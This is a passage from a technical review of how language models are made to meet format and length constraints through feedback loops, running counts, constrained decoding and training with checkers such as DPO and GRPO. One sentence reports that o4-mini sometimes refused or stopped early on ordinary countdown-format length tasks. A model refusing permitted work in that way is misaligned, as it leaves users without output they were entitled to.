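More detailed feedback made little difference in three of the four tasks, and in those three, 25 fresh answers did better than any kind of feedback. Fresh answers also use fewer tokens per attempt, because the feedback prompts included every earlier answer and grew longer each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from enough guesses and a reliable checker.

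Blocksworld is the exception. Describing the first error there raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, and listing every error did no better.

The difference may lie in how clearly an error message shows the fix. If two connected points are both red, changing one to blue may create a new clash elsewhere, so the message is of limited use. Most formatting messages are more like instructions. A model can follow "remove 4 commas" directly, and doing so rarely breaks anything else. That would explain why detail helps more in DVR. If so, detail should help less when constraints are tightly connected, such as a requirement to write at least 60 words in no more than two sentences.

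Two newer studies fall between these results. *GraphInstruct* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to produce networks that met a list of conditions. Full feedback raised the quality score by 0.061 compared with retrying without any checks, from a starting point of about 0.75. A pass/fail signal alone produced 75% of this gain. Naming the type of condition that failed and giving the expected and observed values each added about 13% of the gain.

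In DVR, the corresponding share for a pass/fail signal was 49% with Llama 3.1 8B, measured from a single response. Both figures include the benefit of knowing when to stop, so they make pass/fail signals look better than the comparison with rejection sampling does.

*Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) tested feedback on database queries. When the feedback indicated little more than whether a query was right, the model scored 61.0% on one benchmark and 90.7% on another. Identifying the kind of error raised these scores to 64.7% and 92.5%. Pointing to the faulty part of the query improved them further, but required an average of 3.1 revisions, up from 2.3 with the simplest feedback.

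### Revising or starting again

Fresh attempts account for much of the gain, so a developer might skip revision and sample new responses instead. For length constraints, the better choice depends on how often the model already comes close to the target length. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had Llama 3 8B summarize video transcripts and counted a summary as successful if its length was within a set tolerance of the target.

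With a 50-word target, 79.7% of single summaries succeeded. Writing several summaries and keeping the one closest to the target raised this to 98.5%, and revising a summary once with feedback about its length raised it to 97.6%. With a 150-word target, the model usually wrote too little, and only 55.6% of single summaries succeeded. Keeping the closest of several summaries raised this to 83.5%, while one revision with feedback raised it to 92.6%.

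The difference between revision and sampling was larger for targets in tokens, which the model handled badly. At 100 tokens, sampling raised the success rate from 8.1% to 20.0%, and revision raised it to 42.2%. If nearly every response misses in the same direction, sampling may produce no good one to choose, but feedback about the length can shift the responses toward the target.

At 200 words, sampling alone reached 53.1% and revision alone reached 57.0%, but combining them by writing several revisions and keeping the closest reached 87.8%.

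### Which models benefit most

Some studies find that weaker models, which have the most room to improve, gain more from feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which used a set of naturally occurring responses, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. *OctoBench* (2026) gave coding agents a list of the checks they had failed. ChatGLM-4.6's ISR rose 16.8 points from 21.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose 7.2 points.

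But a model must also be capable enough to use the feedback. With six constraints, Mistral-7B gained the least of DVR's four models, although it started lowest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Ask, Fail, Repeat* with Meeseeks, a benchmark of more than 700 requests in Chinese. The model could try again twice, each time after receiving a list of the requirements it had missed and the reasons.

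All 11 models improved. GPT-4o-mini's ISR rose from 26.5% to 39.5%, GPT-4o's from 31.2% to 53.1%, and o3-mini's, at high reasoning effort, from 58.3% to 78.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, rising from 35.9% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues write that most models gained over 50 percentage points, but the gains in their results range from 13 to 30 points. For every model, the first correction helped more than the second.

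Feedback also reduced the advantage of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ISR was 12 points higher with reasoning on than off for first responses, but only 4 points higher after two corrections. Even after two corrections, GPT-4o met only 59% of word-count requirements, compared with 94% of requirements for a number of items.

Wang and colleagues didn't test how much the models would have gained from two fresh attempts, so part of the improvement may not come from the feedback. Code also did only part of the checking, since a language model picked out the relevant text and judged the requirements that had no rule.

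Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 the best checkers from their search as tools and let it decide when to run them, but encouraged it to run at least one on a draft before answering. Its IFBench score rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. The gains were smaller on the other three benchmarks, which don't test formatting: 6.6 points on AIME (competition mathematics), 3.9 on LiveCodeBench (programming), and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions).

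The IFBench score rose 17 points even though each checker returns only "true" or "false". The model could see which check had failed, much as in the DVR comparison that named the constraint, but it received no counts. However, the search had fitted these checkers to IFBench's wording, so the gain is probably larger than a developer would see on new requests. The study also had no control in which the model revised its draft without the tools.

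### When exact feedback is not enough

The newest direct test, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses much stronger models. It ran 19 models through a loop with up to eight revisions. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation. For an exact word count, the message gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing required words.

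They used 480 requests for each of three kinds of task. The first required an exact word count and certain words. The second mainly required words in set positions, and the third combined a number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. The table shows how often a selection of the models met every constraint by the end:

| Model | Exact word count | Word positions | Sentence rules |
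|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The best models almost always succeeded, but it's unclear how much of that success came from the checker's messages. The figures include first drafts that were already correct, and the study didn't compare full messages with a pass/fail signal or with fresh attempts. Repeated revision clearly helped with exact word counts, where several models kept improving into the later rounds. On the other two tasks, most of the progress came early.

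When several models revised the same drafts toward an exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B finished 42 to 77 points ahead of the others, so differences in the first draft don't explain the gap between models. Size doesn't explain it either, since Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, did better on exact word counts than Qwen3 32B (30.0%) and several much newer systems.

To test how models respond to a feedback message, Jiang and colleagues gave ten models fixed texts and asked them to add or remove different numbers of words. The results differed by model. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between removing ten words and adding 20. Gemma 2 9B's typical edit came fairly close to the requested change, but a near miss still fails an exact count, and the model reached the exact target in only 29.6% of the full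 runs.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models don't fully use the corrections they receive. It ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause.

In 84.8% of the failed word-count runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly, and 55.4% of the failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row. The more a model had repeated itself in the first four revisions, the less likely it was to succeed in the next four. A system can detect repetition by comparing each new draft with the earlier ones, and stop early.

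When a model starts repeating itself, one possible remedy is to delete the earlier drafts and messages from the conversation, leaving only the request, the current draft and the latest feedback. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 203 such runs with Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B. The next draft became more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

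Having a different model revise the draft may work better than having the original model revise it. Qwen3 14B reached the exact word count on only 15.8% of its own drafts, while Llama 3.1 8B reached it on 84.6% of the same drafts with the same kind of feedback.

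## Can a program guide the model while it is still writing?

A revise loop works on a finished text, so if the text is 200 words too long, the model has to choose which points to cut and then reconnect the rest. A program that reports the length as the model writes can prevent much of this work. If the program reports after 300 words that 100 remain, the model can skip a minor point and start its conclusion.

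A stricter approach is to have the program block any next word that would break a constraint. This makes some constraints impossible to violate, but it works badly for length constraints.

### A running count after each sentence

Xiao and colleagues found that models misjudge the length of their own writing, so they used ordinary software to do the counting. The software pauses the model at the end of each sentence, measures the text so far and inserts a short note such as `used_words=31`. The model then continues from the annotated text, using a prompt that defines the notes. The same method can track words, tokens or sentences with only a change to the counting function.

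Suppose a user asks for a 50-word explanation of why leaves change color. The writing might go like this:

| Sentence | Count inserted | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures sunlight. | 16 | 34 |
| As the days grow shorter, the tree stops making chlorophyll and the green slowly fades. | 31 | 19 |
| Yellow and orange pigments, which were there all along, then become visible. | 43 | 7 |
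| Some trees also make red pigments. | 49 | 1 |

After the third count, the model has room for only one short sentence, so it writes one and stops. It ends one word short because it receives counts only between sentences and still has to estimate the length of the last sentence itself.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on three small models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B without and with the running count. Word and token counts were on target if they came within ten of the requested number, which ranged from 100 to 400. Sentence counts had to match the target exactly, and targets ranged from 5 to 30. An LLM judge scored quality out of 5 for the summaries and biographies, and out of 10 for the answers to open questions.

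| Task and unit | On target | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Report summaries, words | 6.1% → 47.5% | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Report summaries, sentences | 35.6% → 79.5% | 4.91 → 4.82 |
| Biographies, words | 8.6% → 73.7% | 3.12 → 3.14 |
| Biographies, sentences | 26.4% → 97.9% | 3.11 → 3.09 |
| Open questions, words | 14.7% → 56.3% | 8.06 → 7.50 |
| Open questions, tokens | 9.4% → 37.1% | 7.83 → 6.78 |
| Open questions, sentences | 48.7% → 91.2% | 7.57 → 7.51 |

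The method did best on sentence counts, probably because each pause comes when the count changes. Quality hardly changed on summaries and biographies, but it fell on open questions when the target was in words or tokens. Aiming for the target length sometimes made the answer worse. A long government report has enough material for any of these lengths, but a simple question may not.

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, reversed most of this damage. The researchers had the model answer about 10,000 questions and changed each stated target to roughly the length of the model's answer. They then inserted the correct count after each sentence and trained the model on the result. Quality on open questions rose to 8.07 for word targets and 8.01 for token targets, and the average miss on word targets fell from 21 words to 14. However, the model met sentence targets exactly only 78.6% of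 the time, down from 91.2%.

The counts were still necessary after training. A model trained on the same kind of answers but without the counts came within ten words of the target 24.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the model that received them.

Adding a worked example to the prompt had less predictable effects. For report summaries, it raised the share with the exact number of sentences requested from 79.5% to 94.8%, but lowered the share within ten words of the target length from 47.5% to 17.3%.

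Counting takes almost no computing time, but the pauses can slow a large service. These services generate many responses together in batches, and stopping one response to insert a count interrupts the batch.

### Counts inside sentences

Markergen, an earlier method, inserts counts inside sentences as well as between them. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. The model first plans the content and assigns a number of words to each part. It then writes a draft without having to meet the limit strictly. Finally, it rewrites the draft while software inserts counts, and it can try again if the result misses the target.

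The counts become more frequent toward the end. For a 200-word target, they appear after words 100, 150, 175 and so on, halving the number of words left each time. This avoids interrupting the model at the beginning and gives it more precise information when it has to finish.

Across four sets of tasks and five models, Markergen's average length error was 5.57% of the target, compared with 18.32% for a method that planned and wrote several responses without counts and kept the one closest to the target. When Qwen2.5-7B had to write between 100 and 150 words, it missed the range 0.5% of the time with Markergen and 63% of the time with the comparison method.

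The method relied on the external counter for its accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B inserted the counts itself, its average error was 15% to 35%, depending on how often it counted. When software did the counting, the full method's error was about 4% to 5%.

Yuan and colleagues made the comparison method keep generating responses until it had used more tokens than Markergen, so their finding that Markergen used about two thirds as many tokens doesn't show that it uses few tokens. Xiao and colleagues built their own version of Markergen and report that it uses about five times as many tokens as a single pass with counts between sentences.

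In Xiao and colleagues' tests on report summaries, Llama 3.1 8B came within ten words of the target 54.5% of the time with Markergen and 43.2% of the time with word counts between sentences. But Markergen's quality score was lower, at 3.54 compared with 4.72. With Qwen3-8B, Markergen did worse on both measures. Xiao and colleagues blame its interruptions inside sentences and errors that carry over from one stage to the next, although their version of Markergen may also differ from the original.

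### Letting the model keep the count

Both methods need software that can interrupt the model, which isn't possible with many hosted models. A simpler alternative is to have the model number its own words. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) told models to draft a numbered list of words and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph.

They tested two versions of this prompt and two plain ones on summaries of a single document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with targets from 20 to 5,000 words. Counting helped four of the six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved the most: its average deviation fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Llama 3.1 70B was already within 2.7% with a plain prompt and did not improve. On a story-writing task, plain prompts worked better for five of the six models.

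On another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, counting used 2% more tokens and took 57% longer, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. The token increase is probably small because the total includes the long document the model had to read.

The final paragraph has no numbers in it, so the model can add or lose words during the rewrite. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, avoid this by keeping the numbers in the final text. The model writes a countdown marker before every word, and software deletes the markers afterwards. A five-word answer would look like this:

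`<5>Leaves <4>turn <3>red <2>in <1>autumn. <0>`

With the countdown, the model only has to write a number one lower than the last, so it never has to work out how much it has written. When asked for texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any subject, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with a plain prompt and 94.2% with the countdown.

On 175 more varied requests, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact length matches from 9.7% to 74.9%, but its quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote an ordinary draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, it still hit the exact length 66.9% of the time, and its quality score rose to 5.33. Drafting first lets the model work out the content before the countdown markers break up the text.

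The countdown more than doubles the amount of text the model has to produce, and it doesn't work well with every model. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers, which raised its average length error from 4% to 48% on the free-choice texts.

### Blocking tokens that break a rule

Unlike a running count, *constrained decoding* limits which tokens the model can generate. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *p*(*t*) is the original probability of an allowed token *t*, and *Z* is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability of *t* is *p*(*t*) / *Z*.

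In the leaf response at the start of this topic, the model wrote "Some trees, such as maples", although the user wanted no commas. Suppose that after "Some trees" the model had only three options:

| Next token | Original probability | With commas blocked |
|---|---|---|
| , | 50% | 0% |
| also | 30% | 60% |
| turn | 20% | 40% |

Here *Z* is 0.5, so the other two probabilities double. The model can't write a comma, and will probably continue with "also". Because a token can contain several characters, the software has to block every token that contains a comma.

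The developer usually writes the rules as a grammar or a pattern that describes all permitted responses. This pattern covers two of the three constraints on the leaf response:

`(\* [^,\n]+\n){4}`

The pattern describes a line made up of an asterisk, a space, and one or more characters other than commas and line breaks. The `{4}` at the end requires exactly four such lines. After the fourth, the only permitted token is the one that ends the response. A grammar for JSON works the same way, for instance by requiring a closing bracket for every opening one.

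Such a pattern guarantees only the form, so a bullet point containing a single letter would satisfy it. The prompt should still state the constraints, so that the model plans for four points and doesn't have a fifth one cut off. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left out tests that applied a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, because the output was incoherent.

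### Why a forced word count can cut a text off

A pattern can count words too. If it allows exactly ten, the software can block the end of the response until the tenth word and then block everything else. The result might be:

"Leaves change color because the tree stops making chlorophyll and"

When a program holds the model to exactly ten words, the output may not be a complete sentence. Requiring a period at the end doesn't help much, because the model can end with "and." Ordinary constrained decoding checks only whether some permitted ending still exists, however unnatural. By the time the word limit rules out every good ending, the model can no longer choose a different sentence.

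The same problem affects JSON when the number of tokens is limited. In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) gave two small models 100 requests for JSON and allowed 10% more tokens than the reference answer needed. Only 4% to 36% of the outputs were valid with three existing constrained decoding systems and the usual method of choosing each token. Most of the others ran out of tokens before the JSON was complete, often because the models had used them on spaces and line breaks.

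TruncProof calculates at every step how many tokens it would take to finish the JSON, and blocks any token that would leave too few to do so. All its outputs were valid, but only 21% from one model and 2% from the other matched the reference answer. A search through alternative continuations raised these figures to 58% and 41%, but made generation 11 to 20 times slower.

Ordinary prose has no closing bracket to mark its end, but a program can look for the ends of sentences. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes MinimalLM, which shortens answers by raising the probability of the token that ends a response. Without checking for sentence endings, it cut off 59.3% of answers in the middle of a sentence or other structure. One answer that was supposed to give five examples stopped partway through the third.

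The full system also asks the model for a complete answer of about 200 words, and applies the extra pressure to stop only where a sentence or structure has ended. It cut off none of 990 answers and used 47.6% fewer tokens than the unmodified models. Its answers averaged 8.04 out of 10 from an LLM judge, against 8.42 for the full-length answers and 6.46 for answers truncated to save the same number of tokens.

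The instruction alone saved 45.3% of the tokens and left only 0.6% of answers cut off, so most of the benefit came from telling the model about the limit in advance, which let it plan a short answer. An answer that ends on a full sentence can still be incomplete. The judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers, up from 12.6% for the unmodified models, although it overstated these omissions compared with a human reader.

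A more ambitious approach estimates the future at every step. Ctrl-G, from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), trains a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. It uses the simpler model to estimate how likely the finished text is to meet the constraint if the next token is *t*. The new probability of *t* is then proportional to:

(the language model's probability of *t*) × (the estimated chance of meeting the constraint after *t*)

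Suppose the tenth word must end a sentence. Before the model chooses the ninth word, the program estimates how likely each candidate is to allow this and lowers the probability of those that make it unlikely. With this guidance, a seven-billion-parameter language model beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting and continuing text under such constraints. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) develops the same kind of estimate for texts of a fixed length.

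### Does blocking make the answers worse?

Blocking a token can push a model toward a worse answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the format requires "89000". With the comma blocked, the model might add an extra zero and write "890000".

Lee and colleagues measured how much of the harm comes from blocking and how much from the request for a format. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for the answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX:

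| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the accuracy loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format reduced accuracy only slightly further and made many more responses valid. Letting the models answer freely first, then put the answer into the required format in a second call, improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

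Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when a grammar forced one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, to write XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen when the grammar enforced JSON.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. Across eleven open-weight models, enforcing the format generally maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that also excluded impossible answers. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the rule allowed only four-letter answers.

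They also prove that blocking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the reasoning before the answer stays the same and the answer obeys the rule. This follows from the formula above, because *Z* is never more than 1 and dividing by it can't make a permitted token less likely.

The two studies differ partly in what they count as correct. Nguyen and colleagues treat an answer in the wrong format as wrong, so replacing "89,000" with "890000" doesn't lower the score. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted responses, so the same change would lower it. The stricter standard suits software that can read only one format, but a person reading a chat response would much prefer "89,000".

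Both experiments on blocking used problems with a single correct answer, so they are weaker evidence about essays or emails, where blocking a comma might make a sentence awkward but not wrong.

### Choosing when to act

The best time to act depends mainly on how early a program can recognize a violation:

| Constraint | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON, a fixed number of bullet points, a forbidden character | During writing, by blocking tokens | Each token either keeps the rule or breaks it |
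| A number of sentences, an approximate length | During writing, with a running count | The model can adjust its content and plan an ending |
| An exact number of words | During writing, then by revision | A running count brings the text close, and a small edit can correct the rest |
| A required keyword | After writing | The keyword could still appear at any point until the text ends |

There is little direct evidence on whether guidance or revision works better for exact lengths. Xie and Lee compared their countdown with a method in which GPT-4.1 repeatedly wrote new answers while seeing its earlier attempts. The repeated attempts hit the exact length 67.4% of the time, almost the same as the countdown with a draft, and scored higher for quality (5.78 versus 5.33). But they took an average of eight rounds, while the countdown with a draft needed one call to the model.

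A later revision can also break the format that blocking enforced. If the model shortens a response with four bullet points, it may merge two of them, so the software should enforce the same pattern during the revision.

For many developers, the choice depends on what the model's provider allows. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast supported constrained decoding only for JSON. A developer can still use this to control the number of bullet points. For example, to get four, the developer can require a JSON object with four text fields and have ordinary software print each field as a bullet point.

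## What happens when checkers are used to train the model?

A revise loop or a running count must be repeated for every user request. Training with a checker happens in advance, so that the model can later meet more constraints on its first attempt without the checker.

A model that fails a request on one attempt may pass it on another, so there are usually some successful responses that training can make more common. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, had two small models answer IFEval's prompts up to 64 times. The share of prompts with at least one passing response was over 20 percentage points higher than the share passed on a single attempt.

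### Three ways to use a verdict

Suppose a model writes four responses to the leaf request, which asked for under 100 words, exactly four bullet points and no commas:

| Response | Under 100 words | Four bullet points | No commas | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 |
| D | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on passing responses. The developer keeps response A, discards the others and trains the model to reproduce A when given the request. The model therefore learns nothing from the responses that failed.

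*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the failures too. The developer pairs a passing response with a failing one, such as A with D, and trains the model to favor A. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. If π(A) is the probability that the model gives to response A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(D) / π₀(D))])

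The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.2 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, the loss falls to about 0.56.

The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program gives each response a numerical *reward*, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Most recent work on formatting constraints uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same request. The *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage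 less likely.

The reward can be all or nothing, which means 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise. It can also give partial credit, such as the share of constraints that the response meets. The two rules produce different advantages for the four responses:

| Response | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
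| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

In the all-or-nothing case, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. Response B, which failed only because of its commas, gets the same penalty as D, whereas partial credit gives the two different rewards.

If every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes this as a common obstacle on difficult problems, where every attempt fails. If each response passes with probability *p*, an all-or-nothing reward gives all *N* responses the same score with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is 6.3%, that happens to 77% of groups of four and 35% of groups of 16. Partial credit helps because failing responses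 can still get different rewards if they fail by different amounts.

Groups with almost equal rewards cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much the rewards differ. If three of four responses meet all three constraints, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it missed one constraint or all three. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) identifies this division as a weak point in training with multiple constraints.

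Partial credit seems to matter most for weak models. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with an all-or-nothing reward and with partial credit, and measured their average ISR on seven benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.3% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 41.7% with partial credit. The four-billion-parameter model rose from 59.4% to 62.8% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 62.4% with partial credit. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also found almost no difference on a set of requests with multiple constraints, with results of 23.6% and 39.1% for the all-or-nothing reward and 23.3% and 39.0% for partial credit.

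### Learning from passing responses and pairs

Zhang and colleagues used DVR to produce training data for the same models whose responses it revises. Each successful revision gives a DPO pair in which the revised response is preferred over the original. They kept a pair only if the share of constraints met differed by more than 0.4 between the two responses. For a request with one or two constraints, fixing one is enough. With six, the revision has to meet at least three more constraints than the original, so a revision that fixes a response's only fault doesn't qualify.

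The table shows the ISR before and after training, with no worked examples in the prompt and no revision:

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% → 85.0% | 23.8% → 47.0% | 3.7% → 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 83.7% | 23.2% → 55.6% | 6.3% → 17.0% |

These gains are large, but training doesn't replace the other methods. With six constraints, the trained Llama 3.1 8B still did worse than the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt, even before the untrained model revised its answers. But the trained model needs neither a longer prompt nor extra calls.

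Dong and colleagues in Alibaba's Qwen team developed AutoIF and tested it with both fine-tuning and DPO. A response that passes more than half of the checking functions serves as a good example, and one that passes none can serve as the rejected response in a DPO pair. They tried DPO both *offline*, with pairs prepared before training starts, and *online*, where the model being trained writes new responses in each round and the functions sort these into new pairs.

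They trained Qwen2-7B, which started with a loose ISR of 43.6% on IFEval. Either Qwen2-72B or GPT-4 generated the training data, including the functions:

| Training | Data from Qwen2-72B | Data from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| Fine-tuning and offline DPO | 44.7% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning and online DPO | 46.6% | 59.5% |

The choice of model to generate the data mattered more than the training method. GPT-4 also produced more data (15,000 pairs versus 4,000), but quantity probably explains little of its lead, since training on one sixty-fourth of its pairs still brought the score to nearly 55%.

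Training on GPT-4's data showed no such advantage on FollowBench, which relies on a model judge and includes many constraints that code can't test. Online DPO raised the score from 52.3% to 55.7% with GPT-4's data and to 56.6% with Qwen2-72B's. Much of the extra gain on IFEval therefore seems specific to the kind of constraint the functions check.

Strong models gained less. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on data it had generated raised its loose ISR on IFEval from 83.8% to 85.6%. Its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed.

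Raising the pass threshold from one half to 80% of the functions improved the models and gave the best results. Results declined at 100%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to less data remaining.

### IF-RLVR: rewarding every response

Model developers were training on formatting constraints before they used checkers as rewards. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the most common approach in technical reports is to generate example data. Nvidia, for instance, combined artificial requests with IFEval's constraint types for its Nemotron-4 340B model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an openly released model, with a final stage of RLVR, but the model's IFEval score rose only from 81.1% to 82.4% during that stage.

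IF-RLVR, which Pyatkin and colleagues developed mainly at the same institute, trains on a much wider range of constraints. Its data comes from combining existing requests with new constraints:

1. A program picks a request at random from the data used for Tülu 3's fine-tuning.
2. It adds between one and six constraints, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and the 29 training types that accompany IFBench. None of IFBench's 58 test types appear.
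3. It consults a list of known conflicts to avoid impossible combinations.

Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and GRPO compared them. A typical run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight processors.

The reward for a response with *n* constraints is:

reward = *v*₁*m*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*m*₂*w*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*m*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *v* is the checker's verdict on a constraint, and *m* and *w* are a multiplier and a weight that can make some constraints count more than others. If every *m* and *w* is 1 and a pass counts as 1, the reward is the number of constraints met. The four leaf responses then get rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which give the same advantages as the partial-credit column above. If the comma constraint had a weight of 2, the rewards would be 4, 2, 3 and 1. Response C, which has no commas, would then have an advantage of +0.45,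 and response B would have −0.45.

The main experiment started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through DPO but not the final RLVR stage. The scores rose on both benchmarks, and some types of constraint improved much more than others:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5% | 44.6% |
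| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, count | 45.3% | 53.1% |

Pyatkin and colleagues summarize the gains as 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. The starting figures are from the finished Tülu 3 model. Their detailed results give 44.6% on IFBench for this model and 45.9% for another, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, so the summary figure may be an error.

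The gain on IFBench is good evidence that the model learned more than its training constraints, although the new constraints in the test were often related to the training ones. The team that built IFBench also designed the 29 training types to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting, and IFBench tests many of those skills.

Rewards based only on form can also lower response quality, which Yoon and colleagues try to prevent by adjusting the reward.

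### GRPO compared with DPO

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models with GRPO and DPO on the same prompts, using the same checkers. For DPO, five other models wrote the responses. Each of the 31,751 pairs contained one response that met every constraint and one that violated at least one. Training started from Tülu 3 8B either after fine-tuning or after both fine-tuning and an earlier round of general DPO:

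| Starting point | IFEval with DPO | IFEval with GRPO | IFBench with DPO | IFBench with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 76.9% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 79.7% | 89.7% | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO did clearly better on IFEval. The differences on IFBench were much smaller, and 1.3 percentage points of its 300 prompts is only about four prompts.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training data, because GRPO trained the model on its own responses, while DPO trained it on text from other models. In AutoIF, online DPO, which uses the model's own responses, did somewhat better than offline DPO, so online DPO might have narrowed the gap with GRPO here.

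A drawback of DPO for difficult requests is that each pair needs a response that passes. The five models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five. A model trained using GRPO with partial credit can still learn from a prompt when no response is fully correct.

### What carries over to new constraints

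Several of the experiments on IF-RLVR tested which training data helps most.

**Number of constraints.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. One possible reason is that responses to prompts with more constraints vary more in how many they meet, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from.

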